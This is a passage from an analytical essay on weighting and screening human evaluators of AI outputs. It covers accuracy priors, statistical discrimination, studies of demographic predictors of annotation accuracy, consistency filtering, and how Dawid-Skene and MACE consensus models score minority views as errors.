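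A developer who recruits evaluators only from the group with the best average accuracy may get more accurate individuals, but their judgments may be less independent, since people with the same training are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

### Estimating accuracy from a short record

In practice the developer has to estimate *p*. The obvious estimate, the share of gold items an evaluator got right, can produce extreme weights when the evaluator has answered only a few. Someone who answers five out of five correctly has an estimated accuracy of 100 per cent and an infinite weight, and so overrules any number of people with imperfect scores. Li and Liu avoid this with a linear weight, which for yes-or-no questions is proportional to *p* − ½ and so has an upper limit.

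Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that when the true accuracies are unknown, no rule is best for all the values they might take. A developer who wants an optimal rule has to start with an assumption about how accurate evaluators tend to be. If that assumption, the prior, is worth *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and an evaluator then gets *k* of *m* gold items right, the best weight is

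log( (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *m* − *k*) )

The developer in effect adds some imaginary test results to the real ones, so an evaluator who gets five answers out of five right no longer receives an infinite weight. The imaginary results matter less as the real record grows.

Berend and Kontorovich compared the methods by simulating panels of five evaluators. When they drew the evaluators' accuracies from the distribution that the prior assumed, the weights with a prior did best at every record length, and the raw log-odds weights needed about 60 test items to outperform the linear ones. In another simulation, they fixed the accuracies in advance. The weights with a prior still did best on very short records, but the raw log-odds weights did better from about 13 items. A prior therefore helps most when records are short, and a poorly fitting one can hurt once they are reasonably long.

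The developer could use the same prior for everyone, based on the whole pool of evaluators, or a different one for each group.

### What the group average contributes

Economists worked out the second option for employers. Edmund Phelps published the model in 1972, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated and criticised it. The subject is statistical discrimination, which means treating a person differently because of what one believes about the average or spread of that person's group. The employer sees a test score, which equals the worker's true skill plus random noise, and knows the average skill of the worker's group. The best estimate of the worker's skill is

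(1 − *g*) × group average + *g* × own score

where

*g* = variance of true skill / (variance of true skill + variance of noise)

*g* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people in the group. A perfect test has a *g* of 1, so the group average doesn't affect anyone's estimate. If the scores are pure noise, *g* is 0 and everyone in the group gets the same estimate. Psychologists call *g* the reliability of the test, which is different from the reliability of the evaluator.

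Two people with the same score can get different estimates for three reasons.

The simplest reason two people with the same score get different estimates is that their groups have different averages. If *g* is the same for both groups, the person from the lower-scoring group gets a lower estimate at every score, and the difference is (1 − *g*) times the gap between the averages.

The groups may also differ in how widely true skill varies. Where it varies more, a high score is more likely to reflect real skill, so *g* is larger and the score counts for more. The extra weight helps people who score above their group's average and hurts those below it. Phelps assumed that skill varied more among black workers than among white workers, which implies that employers should trust black workers' scores more. Aigner and Cain found this unconvincing, and cited evidence that a college entrance test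 predicted grades less well for black students than for white ones.

That evidence points to the remaining reason, which is that the test is noisier for one group. Suppose two groups of evaluators both average 75 per cent and have the same spread of true accuracy, but *g* is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Someone who scores 95 per cent gets an estimate of 91 in the first group and 83 in the second. Someone who scores 55 per cent gets 59 in the first group and 67 in the second. The noisier test lowers the estimates for the second group's best members and raises them for its weakest, but the average estimate is 75 for both groups.

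These gains and losses no longer cancel out once the developer sets a cut-off. If the developer admits only evaluators with an estimated accuracy of at least 85 per cent, someone in the first group needs a score of 87.5, and someone in the second needs 100. The weaker members of the second group, who would have gained from the noisy test, are below the cut-off anyway. Aigner and Cain describe the extreme case, in which the test is perfect for one group and useless for the other, and the employer hires only people with above-average estimates. The employer then hires half of the first group and nobody from the second, although the two groups are equally skilled. A low cut-off has the opposite effect. A developer who rejects only people with estimates below 65 would require a score of 62.5 from the first group and 50 from the second.

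Aigner and Cain added that a risk-averse employer may also mark down people whose test scores are less reliable, so that the group with the noisier test loses on average as well. They doubted that this penalty is large, because big firms can absorb the risk and a large penalty would give someone a reason to develop a better test. If the penalty is small, the model predicts that low-scoring black workers will earn more than white workers with the same scores, but they knew of no data showing this. They concluded that such theories probably don't explain most discrimination in the labour market. The formula may still be a sound way to estimate skill, because they doubted only how well it describes what employers do.

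A test of evaluators might be noisier if the gold items use a dialect or second language that people sometimes misread. But if the real task uses the same language, those misreadings are real errors and the developer should count them. A test can also underrate a whole group by a fixed amount. Aigner and Cain consider this harmless because an employer can add the amount back. A developer can do that only if they know the amount, which they can't learn from the biased answer key itself.

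### Two evaluators with the same score

Suppose Ana belongs to a group that averages 85 per cent on a task and Ben to one that averages 75 per cent. The developer treats each group average as worth 20 gold items. This number reflects how much the members of a group differ. A value of 20 implies that individual accuracies typically fall within eight or nine points of the group's average. If the members were more alike, the average would be worth more items.

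Ana and Ben each get 18 of 20 gold items right. Ana's group average counts as 17 right answers out of another 20, so her estimated accuracy is (17 + 18)/40 = 0.875. Ben's group average counts as 15 out of another 20, so his is (15 + 18)/40 = 0.825. This is the formula of Phelps and of Aigner and Cain with *g* = 20/40. Ben would have needed to get all 20 gold items right to match Ana's estimate.

The table shows the same calculation with no record and with a longer record. Its last column gives the probability that Ana is right when the two evaluators disagree.

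| Gold items right | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Ana right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 0.850 | 0.750 | 1.73 | 1.10 | 65% |
| 18 of 20 | 0.875 | 0.825 | 1.95 | 1.55 | 60% |
| 180 of 200 | 0.895 | 0.886 | 2.15 | 2.05 | 52% |

When neither has a record, Ana's vote counts 58 per cent more than Ben's, entirely because of their groups. After 20 items it counts 25 per cent more, and after 200 about 5 per cent more. As individual records grow, they gradually replace the group information.

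If only Ana and Ben vote, even a small difference in weight decides every disagreement. After 200 gold items, Ana would still win each time they disagreed, although she would be right only slightly more than half the time. With more voters, small differences often stop mattering. Suppose a third evaluator is right 60 per cent of the time and has a weight of 0.41. When Ana and Ben have no record, Ana outvotes the other two together. Once Ana and Ben have each got 18 out of 20 gold items right, the other two narrowly outvote her. The panel then decides by simple majority, as it would if the developer knew nothing about their groups.

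The averages can also make equally good evaluators look unequal. Suppose Ana and Ben belong to different groups but are both truly right 90 per cent of the time. After 20 gold items, the estimates for evaluators this accurate will average 87.5 per cent in Ana's group and 82.5 per cent in Ben's. This happens even though the developer has both group averages right and the estimates are correct on average across each whole group. Aigner and Cain call this inequality "profoundly disturbing", though they say it should shrink as employers learn more about each worker. They also assume that employers know the true group averages, because competition should drive out those who don't. That is a strong assumption about markets, and it is even stronger when applied to a developer, who may never check the averages.

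### Gold items or a group average

Phelps compared the employer to a traveller who always eats outside the hotel without comparing restaurants first. The habit is rational if finding out about restaurants takes enough time or money and the hotel restaurant is worse at least half the time. By the same reasoning, a developer should rely on group averages only when testing evaluators costs more than the averages save.

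Group averages save surprisingly few gold items in Ana and Ben's case. If half the pool comes from each group, the whole pool averages 80 per cent, and a developer who ignores groups can use that as everyone's starting estimate. Accuracy varies more across the pool than within either group, so this estimate is worth 15 gold items, while a group average is worth 20. If each person answers *m* gold items, the average squared error of the estimates is 0.15/(15 + *m*) without group information and 0.15/(20 + *m*) with it. Knowing a person's group is therefore worth exactly five gold items.

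With no gold items, group information reduces the typical error in an estimate from 10 percentage points to 8.7. After 20 items it reduces the error from 6.5 to 6.1, and after 200 the reduction is negligible. These reductions would be larger if the groups were more than ten points apart, and smaller if they were closer. At the rate in Awwad's example, two-thirds of a cent per answer, five more answers from each of 140 workers would cost less than $5. Physicians' answers would cost far more. Someone also has to write the items, although every evaluator can answer the same ones, and obtaining the group averages costs money too.

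Testing also leaves evaluators less time for real work. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler calculate the best balance for numerical estimates, such as prices, when the developer first scores people on gold items and then uses the scores to correct their other answers. The best number of gold items grows roughly with the square root of the number of items each person answers. For someone who answers 100 items, the best number is 9 if people differ only in how far they tend to overestimate or underestimate, and 15 if they also differ in how erratic they are. They found that these predictions closely matched results on two real datasets, of household prices and American football scores. A developer who also scores evaluators by their agreement with one another needs fewer gold items, but may treat dissent as error.

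Their result doesn't carry over exactly to yes-or-no questions, but it suggests that an efficient test is short. After a short test, group averages still have a good deal of influence. If Ana and Ben got the same score on 9 gold items, their estimates would still differ by almost seven points, or by almost six if they got the same score on 15. A developer who wants individual records to outweigh group averages may therefore need a longer test than efficiency alone would justify.

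Group weights may add very little to the accuracy of the labels, which is what the developer ultimately wants. On a panel of two evaluators from Ana's group and three from Ben's, all without records, a simple majority is right 93.6 per cent of the time if their errors are independent. With group weights, the two from Ana's group can narrowly outvote the other three, and accuracy rises to 93.8 per cent. Keeping the simple majority and adding one person from each group would raise it to 96.4 per cent.

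Using group averages to choose the panel has a much larger effect. A simple majority vote among five evaluators from Ana's group would be right 97.3 per cent of the time, though less often if they tend to make the same mistakes. But a developer who recruits only from Ana's group never tests Ben, so Ben can't build the record that would replace his group's average.

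## Which traits predict reliability, and how well

A group average is worth using only if the groups differ on the task. Researchers have looked for such differences on questions with right answers, where they can check whether a trait predicts accuracy. They have also looked on questions where people sincerely disagree, but there they can check only whether a trait predicts what someone will say.

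### Region, gender and reading habits

Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling, in *The Face of Quality in Crowdsourcing Relevance Labels* (2012), had 263 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge whether pages from online books were relevant to a search topic. They scored each worker by how often their answers matched existing labels from participants in a book-search research project.

The task came in two versions. The strict version paid 50 cents for ten pages, included trap questions and admitted only workers with more than 100 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 95 per cent. The simple version paid 25 cents, had fewer checks and was open to anyone.

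Region had the strongest link to accuracy (p < 0.001, so a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times). Workers in Asia were less accurate than those in America or Europe. The paper plots the spread of scores but gives no regional averages, so a developer could not calculate weights from this finding.

Pay and screening account for some of the overall gap. About 64 per cent of the workers in the strict version were in America, while 61 per cent of those in the simple version were in Asia. Pooling the two therefore compares mostly American workers, screened and better paid, with mostly Asian workers who earned half as much and faced no entry test. But the gap also appeared within each version, where everyone had the same pay and the same checks, so something else must contribute. (Even then, 25 cents buys different amounts in different countries and may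 attract different kinds of worker.)

Language is a likely explanation for the regional difference in accuracy. Kazai and colleagues suggest that many Asian workers lacked the language skills the task required, and they found that the Asian workers who did well spent significantly longer on it than other people. But they did not test anyone's language skills. Region may have been a proxy for reading ability, which a short test could measure directly. A developer who excluded workers in Asia would lose the fluent readers there and keep the poor readers in America and Europe. The finding concerns workers' measured accuracy, which may differ from what employers believe about a nationality.

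The gender gap changed direction between the versions. Women were more accurate in the strict version and men in the simple one, with no significant difference across all 263 workers. The regional mix explains only part of this. Most of the American workers were women and most of the Indian workers were men, so a regional gap in accuracy should put women ahead in both versions, but men led in the simple one. A developer who ran only one version would have learned a rule that failed in the other, even though both used the same pages and question.

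Education had no significant link to accuracy, although the researchers had expected one because the task demanded careful reading. Accuracy correlated positively with how often workers read books (0.19), their age (0.17), and their scores for conscientiousness (0.21) and openness (0.24) on a ten-question personality test. None of these correlations was significant in the simple version alone.

Correlations of this size are of little use for choosing individuals. A correlation of *r* reduces the typical error of a prediction by a share of roughly

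1 − √(1 − *r*²)

which for openness, the best of these predictors, is 3 per cent. The researchers also tested ten characteristics on three sets of workers (strict, simple and combined) and report no correction for the number of tests, so chance may have produced some of the weaker links.

### Reading comprehension and fact-checking

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited a sample of 459 people that matched the US population by sex, age and ethnicity. Each person read ten short passages and, for each one, highlighted the words that answered a question or indicated that the passage held no answer. They scored each response from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference answer, so missing the right words or highlighting extra ones lowered the score.

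After adjusting for question difficulty, Pei and Jurgens found that people with a graduate degree scored 0.060 higher than those with only a high-school education. People aged 50 to 54 scored 0.116 higher than those aged 18 to 25, and women scored 0.031 lower than men. White participants scored 0.062 lower than Asian participants, Black participants 0.092 lower and Hispanic participants 0.149 lower.

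A developer who combined these differences in a regression like the one Li, Zhao and Fuxman proposed would predict a score of 0.76 for a 52-year-old Asian man with a graduate degree and 0.40 for a 20-year-old Hispanic woman with a high-school education. The regression would rank applicants largely by race, age and sex before any of them had read a passage.

Pei and Jurgens note that the racial gaps mirror known inequalities in education and economic opportunity in the United States. The gaps may still matter to someone who needs passages read accurately. But if those inequalities explain the gaps, race stands in for schooling and reading practice, and a test could again measure reading skill directly.

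The gaps are also less certain than they look. Pei and Jurgens checked 50 questions on which people had scored less than 1. On eight, the participants were right and the reference answer was wrong, and on two more both were wrong. They also found that people often highlighted extra words along with the right answer, so a group whose members tend to highlight more words would score lower without having understood any less. Finally, the regression adjusts for differences between questions but not for each person having supplied ten answers. One person's answers are not independent of each other, so the true margins of error are probably wider than the published ones.

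Political views may be more likely to matter in fact-checking. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) asked workers in the United States to rate statements about the pandemic on a six-level scale of truthfulness. Each worker rated six statements, one from each level, and had to supply a web page and a written reason for each rating. The answer key came from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, whose site the researchers removed from the workers' search results. Of the 1,113 people who took part, only 100 finished, and most of the others left before rating anything.

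On a measure that gives credit for near misses, the "very conservative" workers averaged 0.46, while the other four political groups averaged 0.50 or 0.51. The very conservative group scored significantly lower than the conservative and very liberal groups. It had only nine members, though, and one of them was the only worker in the study to rate all six statements correctly.

The size of the effect is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. Its counts of correct ratings imply that very conservative workers were right 20 per cent of the time and very liberal workers 44 per cent, but the accuracies printed beside those counts are 13 and 21 per cent.

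Roitero and colleagues then tried to exploit the difference by weighting the workers' ratings by political views, on a scale from 0.5 to 1, but agreement with PolitiFact did not noticeably improve. They also gave the workers three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, which test whether someone stops to think. The puzzle scores had no significant link to accuracy, and weighting ratings by them did not help either. With about ten ratings per statement, a modest change in each person's weight has little effect on the average.

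### What a degree adds

The evidence that general education predicts accuracy is weak. Kazai and colleagues found no link between the two. In the study by Pei and Jurgens, participants with a graduate degree had a modest advantage, and those with a college degree had a smaller one (0.027) that was not statistically significant. Roitero and colleagues report no strong signal from their workers' other questionnaire answers, which included education.

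Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) analysed how 97 people had rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system and found that education did not predict how consistent a person's ratings were. The study measured consistency rather than accuracy, so more educated evaluators could still have been right more often.

General education is also a poor measure of training in the relevant subject. For example, a person with a doctorate in history has no special ability to check a drug dose. None of these four studies compared licensed professionals with other people on the same AI outputs, so they do not test Coyne's advice to put people with relevant expertise first.

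Ghafouri and colleagues give an example where expertise might have helped. One evaluator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, but a rating of 0 to a request for the same dangerous information in different technical language. The researchers suggest that people without the relevant knowledge may have no basis for judging such content, and that developers could identify this content by comparing non-experts' ratings with an expert's. This is plausible, but the example is a single person, and the researchers also explain the difference as an effect of wording.

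Some factual judgments may not need experts. When Roitero and colleagues averaged the ratings of ten workers, the averages were generally higher for statements that PolitiFact had rated as more truthful. The workers could not reliably separate neighbouring levels, such as "false" and "pants-on-fire", but when the researchers merged PolitiFact's six levels into three, the average ratings differed significantly between all of them. A lay panel may therefore be good enough to separate broadly true statements from broadly false ones, though finer distinctions still require a specialist.

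To find out what a credential is worth, a developer could have people with and without it evaluate the same AI outputs, then check their answers against a key from a source independent of both groups. The developer should also give everyone a short test. If the test predicts accuracy equally well for both groups, the credential's only benefit is that it saves the developer from giving the test.

### Work traces and early results

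Behavioural features describe the individual, so they should predict accuracy better than a group trait does. In *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018), Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues recorded the clicks, scrolling, mouse movements, key presses and pauses of 106 workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search. They then trained models on these traces to predict whether each answer matched an expert's.

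The main test was the cold-start case, in which the model had seen none of a worker's previous answers. A model that always predicted that the worker's answer was correct would have been right 65.6 per cent of the time. The best behavioural model, which used the order of a worker's actions, such as a click followed by a scroll, was right 68.8 per cent of the time. An older method based on totals, such as the number of clicks, did worse than always predicting "correct".

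Goyal and colleagues also predicted each worker's accuracy over the last five answers. For new workers, the typical error fell from about 23.7 percentage points to 21.7. This 8 per cent reduction is small, but larger than the 3 per cent from openness in the study by Kazai and colleagues. Five answers give a noisy measure of accuracy, so no method could have predicted it very closely.

Work traces were more useful for combining answers. A plain majority vote was right 64.9 per cent of the time, and a vote weighted by predicted correctness was right 72.0 per cent of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the gain, because 72.0 per cent is the best result among several cut-offs for ignoring doubtful answers, and the model could have seen the same workers on other pages during training. Just over half of the items had only one answer, so weighting could not change their result. More than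 a quarter had two answers, which give no majority when they disagree, so part of the gain probably came from breaking ties.

Behavioural features can also reintroduce group differences. The accurate Asian workers in the 2012 study spent longer on each batch than other people. If a developer's model learned from fluent readers to associate slow work with poor work, it would give lower ratings to careful people reading in a second language, even if it had no data on where they lived.

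A person's own early results predict accuracy much better than group traits do. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied workers who spent weeks or months describing pictures, writing questions and answers about them, or checking other people's questions and answers. Among those who completed at least 100 question-writing tasks, average accuracy was 88.4 per cent at the start and 87.5 per cent at the end. Individual workers' accuracy changed by about three percentage points on average.

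This stability makes prediction easy. Hata and colleagues predicted workers' accuracy over the last tenth of their work, for workers who had completed at least 200 question-writing tasks. The mean error was 6.9 percentage points when they predicted the all-worker average for everyone, and 3.4 when they used each worker's own average on the first five tasks.

The five tasks contained 70 pieces of work, however, because in each one the worker wrote seven questions and answers about each of two pictures. Other workers judged the accuracy of this work by majority vote. This consensus-based estimate is fairly safe for plain facts about pictures. When the researchers checked 1,000 of the majority's decisions, they agreed with 98.2 per cent.

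The workers were also a selected group. All lived in the United States and had approval ratings of at least 95 per cent, and the prediction covered only those who stayed for 200 tasks. In a separate experiment, Hata and colleagues found that weaker workers tend to leave. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to one of two standards and rejected work from anyone who scored below 96 per cent on hidden test items under the strict standard, or below 70 per cent under the lenient one. Average accuracy was about the same under both. But of the 267 workers who faced the strict standard and could see their own scores, 200 stopped once they fell below it instead of becoming more careful. A developer can therefore expect a strict standard to change who does the work more than how well each person does it.

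These results support the assumption behind reliability weights, that each person's accuracy is fairly steady and can be estimated from a short record, but only for simple, repetitive tasks about pictures. Accuracy may be far less steady for a person who judges chatbot answers on medicine one day and tax law the next.

### From group averages to individual opinions

On contested judgments, group averages often differ. In another part of their study, Pei and Jurgens asked 262 people to rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, Black participants rated the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian participants did, and Hispanic participants rated them 0.41 points lower than Asian participants did. People aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Ratings did not differ significantly by gender or education level.

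A developer who concluded that a particular Black evaluator will find a particular comment more offensive would commit the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each of its members. The name goes back to work by the sociologist William Robinson in 1950. Suppose that, of two groups of equal size, one calls 55 per cent of borderline comments offensive and the other calls 45 per cent offensive. A survey of enough people will detect this difference. But someone who guesses "offensive" for every member of the first group and "not offensive" for every member of the second will be right only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

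Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much a model gains from knowing people's group traits when it also learns from each person's own answers. They used 111,780 judgments by 5,002 people on whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model had a separate component for each person, trained on that person's judgments. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes.

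The real groups did no better than the random ones. On a 100-point score that gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal importance, predictions for women scored 62.2 without group information, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled ones. For men the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. No difference was statistically significant for any trait. The experiment tested one trait at a time, so it could have missed an effect specific to, say, older women without a degree.

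In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) removed that limitation. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, and trained a language model, Llama 3, to predict each person's rating. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the person's traits (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary number that identified the person, or both.

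When the model had already been given other ratings by the same people, the four traits (age, gender, race and education) improved its predictions a little. Each person's identifying number improved them much more, and adding the traits to the number made no substantial difference. The small gain from traits came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so that the combination identified them individually. For people with common combinations, the traits did not consistently improve predictions.

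The researchers then tested the cold-start case, with people the model had never seen. The gain from traits was negligible.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), by contrast, found that traits improved predictions of individual ratings, while an identifying number made them worse than using the text alone. An identifying number helps only if the model has seen enough of that person's ratings, and this model may have seen too few. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that the datasets and the design of the models may matter, but they do not settle the question. The content of the texts may matter too, since traits seem to count for more when a text attacks the evaluator's own group.

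Some of the apparent conflict arises because studies make different comparisons. Gordon's team (2022), using the same toxicity data as the 2023 experiment, reported that a model with both traits and individual identities did well. But the team compared it with a model that used group information alone and one that predicted a single answer for everybody. Neither comparison shows what traits add to a model that already uses individual identities.

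A statistically significant effect can also be too small to predict individual answers well. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 people pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether a moderator could fairly delete one and keep the other. Age, politics and education all had significant effects on people's answers. For example, the odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for people with only a high-school education as for people with a bachelor's degree. If 30 per cent of the graduates accepted it, about 25 per cent of the high-school group would. A five-point gap could matter a good deal in a survey of public opinion, but knowing someone's education would help very little in predicting their answer.

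Lerner and colleagues also trained separate models on the answers of different groups. A model trained on a group's own answers usually predicted that group no better than a model trained on another group's answers. Some groups, such as people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict whichever model the researchers used.

The two sets of findings are compatible because groups can differ on average while their members differ from one another much more. Developers have reason to consider group averages when they want a pool that reflects the population, but to predict how one evaluator will answer, they need that evaluator's own record.

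### Predictable answers and correct answers

A model could predict an evaluator's answers perfectly without showing whether they are right. For example, it could learn that one person rates most emails as rude, but that would not show whether the person's ratings are reliable. Comparing the ratings with other people's does not settle the question either.

Pei and Jurgens compared their offensiveness ratings with the scores that an earlier project had given the same comments. White participants' average ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the earlier scores, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. Pei and Jurgens conclude that the earlier scores mostly reflect the views of White annotators. A developer who treated those scores as the correct answers would conclude that White evaluators were more reliable.

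Both conclusions may be too strong. Each comment received about nine ratings from a sample that matched the US population, so most raters were White. The White average for a comment therefore usually combined several ratings, while the Black or Asian average often came from one person. Averaging several ratings reduces noise, which raises the correlation with almost any standard, even if all groups hold the same views. A fair comparison would use the same number of ratings from each group.

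Lerner and colleagues asked people for their own view and for their guess at the "average American's" view. The share of guesses that matched the person's own view ranged from 73 per cent among LGBTQ+ participants to 90 per cent among those over 67. But without a survey to check the guesses against, these figures do not show which group judged public opinion better. A group whose members assume everyone agrees with them will guess accurately if it holds the majority view.

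### Filtering evaluators by consistency

A developer can measure consistency without an answer key, and so might use it to screen evaluators even on contested questions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined this possibility in two datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people read requests to an AI system and rated from 0 to 100 how much harm a helpful answer would do.

The researchers first compared each person's ratings of very similar items, and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In PRISM, 20 per cent of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36 per cent. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other, so a careful person should have rated the two differently. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29 per cent of the ratings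 differed by more than 15 points. That is still a lot, but a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

To compare evaluators, they used another measure. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and a label counted only if all three models agreed on it. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, the researchers calculated

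inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same person's ratings

A ratio well below 1 means that the person gives similar ratings to requests on the same theme, while a ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to the ratings. Most people averaged below 1. The scores formed a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad evaluators.

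Traits explained almost none of this. The researchers tested race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion, sexual orientation, social media use, experience of toxic content and three psychological factors. The largest effect was for women, whose ratios were 0.044 higher, but it was not significant at the usual level. The results on PRISM were similar. The researchers conclude that developers cannot use these traits to screen out inconsistent evaluators in advance.

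Traits also had little to predict, because how consistent a person looked depended much more on the theme than on the person. Of the variation that remained in their PluriHarms model, about 11 per cent lay between people and 51 per cent between themes, with the rest unexplained.

Consistent evaluators did differ from the others in one respect: they were stricter. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and average rating was −0.65. The researchers then simulated five-person panels that judged a request harmful if most members rated it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent evaluators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests.

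The headline figure may overstate the effect. According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half of evaluators voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The total of 28 is just under 19 per cent of 150 requests, if the simulation covered that many. In that case, the filter itself would have changed about 11 per cent of verdicts. The researchers also did not test removing a random half of the evaluators, which would have shown how many close verdicts change regardless of who is removed.

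Strict evaluators might also look consistent merely because their ratings are close to the top of the scale. This can happen on the 15-point measure, because someone who never rates anything below 86 cannot produce a gap of 15 points, however carelessly they choose. The ratio avoids this problem because it compares each person's ratings with that person's own spread.

But the ratio can favour strict evaluators in a different way. Every theme is a kind of harm, so mild requests are probably more likely to have no theme, but they can still appear in the random sets, which are drawn from everything the person rated. Suppose 80 of 100 requests have a theme and the other 20 are mild and have none. A strict evaluator gives 100 to every request with a theme and 0 to the mild ones. The ratings within each theme are identical, so the ratio is 0, the best possible score. A lenient evaluator gives 100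 only to the 20 worst requests, which make up a quarter of each theme, and 0 to the rest. The variance is 1,875 within each theme and 1,600 overall, so the ratio is about 1.2, which is worse than random. Yet both evaluators apply a fixed standard and would give the same ratings if asked again.

The example shows that strictness and measured consistency can be strongly linked even if lenient evaluators have equally firm views, though it does not prove that this happened in PluriHarms. The ratio penalises evaluators who distinguish between more and less serious requests on the same theme, which developers would normally want them to do. A better test would repeat identical requests some weeks apart and compare evaluators with similar average ratings.

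A developer who filters by this ratio is choosing a stricter standard of harm, and until someone runs such a test, it is unclear whether the remaining evaluators also have more settled opinions. A stricter standard may suit a product that could help someone sabotage a reactor, but the developer would need to justify it by that risk. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves the reward model.

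## How minority opinion comes to be scored as error

Many datasets of human judgments have no answer key, and on contested questions nobody could write one that every side would accept. A developer who still wants reliability scores has to estimate them from consensus. This works well when each question has a right answer, but when two groups sincerely disagree, the developer ends up treating the larger group's view as correct and the smaller group's view as a series of mistakes.

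### The Dawid-Skene loop

A developer who knew the right answers could easily score the evaluators, and one who knew how accurate each evaluator was could use a weighted vote to get the best guess at the answers. A developer who knows neither has to estimate both together. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this with expectation maximisation, the method of repeated guessing and scoring mentioned earlier. They applied it to patient records, where observers make errors and the patient's true response is unavailable.

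Suppose the evaluators judge whether posts are offensive. The developer first makes a rough guess at the probability that each post is offensive, so a post that four out of five people called offensive gets 0.8. The developer then scores each evaluator against these guesses using an error matrix, a table of how often the evaluator says "offensive" about posts that probably are offensive and about posts that probably aren't.

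The developer next uses the matrices to revise the guesses. For each possible answer *t* to an item,

probability of *t* ∝ (overall frequency of *t*) × (product, over the evaluators, of the chance that each would answer as they did if *t* were right)

and the developer scales the results so that they add up to 1. The revised guesses give new matrices, which in turn give new guesses. If both answers are equally common and each person errs equally often in both directions, the revision is the log-odds vote described earlier, with estimated accuracies in place of known ones.

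Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". Each round fits the votes at least as well as the one before. The procedure can still settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the result can depend on the first guess.

The model assumes that every item has one right answer. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe software that fits the model, using anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health as an example. They say it estimates the true category "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". A patient's health probably meets that condition, but the offensiveness of a joke may not.

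The developer must also assume that evaluators are right more often than wrong. Pullin and colleagues do this by starting from roughly eight imaginary ratings, 60 per cent of them correct. Without such an assumption, the developer can't tell from the votes whether the pool is mostly right or mostly wrong, because swapping every "offensive" and "inoffensive" in the guesses would fit the votes equally well. The assumption therefore makes whatever most evaluators tend to say count as right.

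### Truth or spam

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a simpler model, MACE, designed to identify crowd workers who click through tasks for the money. In this model, an evaluator gives the true answer with some probability, which serves as the reliability score. Otherwise the evaluator "spams", answering from a personal habit unrelated to the item, such as always choosing the first option. The developer estimates the scores, habits and answers with the same kind of loop.

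Hovy and colleagues assume that anyone who tries is always right. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but the assumption keeps the model simple enough to fit from votes alone. As a result, the model cannot account for someone who reads an item carefully and disagrees with the majority.

MACE worked well on tasks with right answers. Hovy and colleagues tested it on three language tasks for which experts had supplied answers, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. Its scores correlated with evaluators' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for each person's average agreement with the others. On the sentence task, the combined answers were right 93 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for a majority vote. When the researchers kept only the three-quarters of items with the most certain answers, accuracy rose to 98 per cent. Discarding the rest may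 be worthwhile on a factual task, but on contested questions the discarded quarter would include many of the items people disagree about.

Hovy and colleagues also point out that removing the evaluator who agrees least with the others always raises the average agreement, however good that person's work is. A developer who keeps doing this will end with one evaluator, and agreement will be perfect only because no one is left to disagree. MACE avoids this by keeping everyone and weighting their answers, but a person's weight can be so low that their answers have little effect.

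### How a faithful evaluator scores 0.68

Suppose a majority and a minority judge whether posts are offensive. Every evaluator gives their own group's view 95 per cent of the time and makes a mistake the other 5 per cent. The groups agree about 70 per cent of the posts and disagree about the other 30 per cent, the divisive items.

Measured against the majority's answers, a majority evaluator scores 0.95. A minority evaluator scores

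0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68

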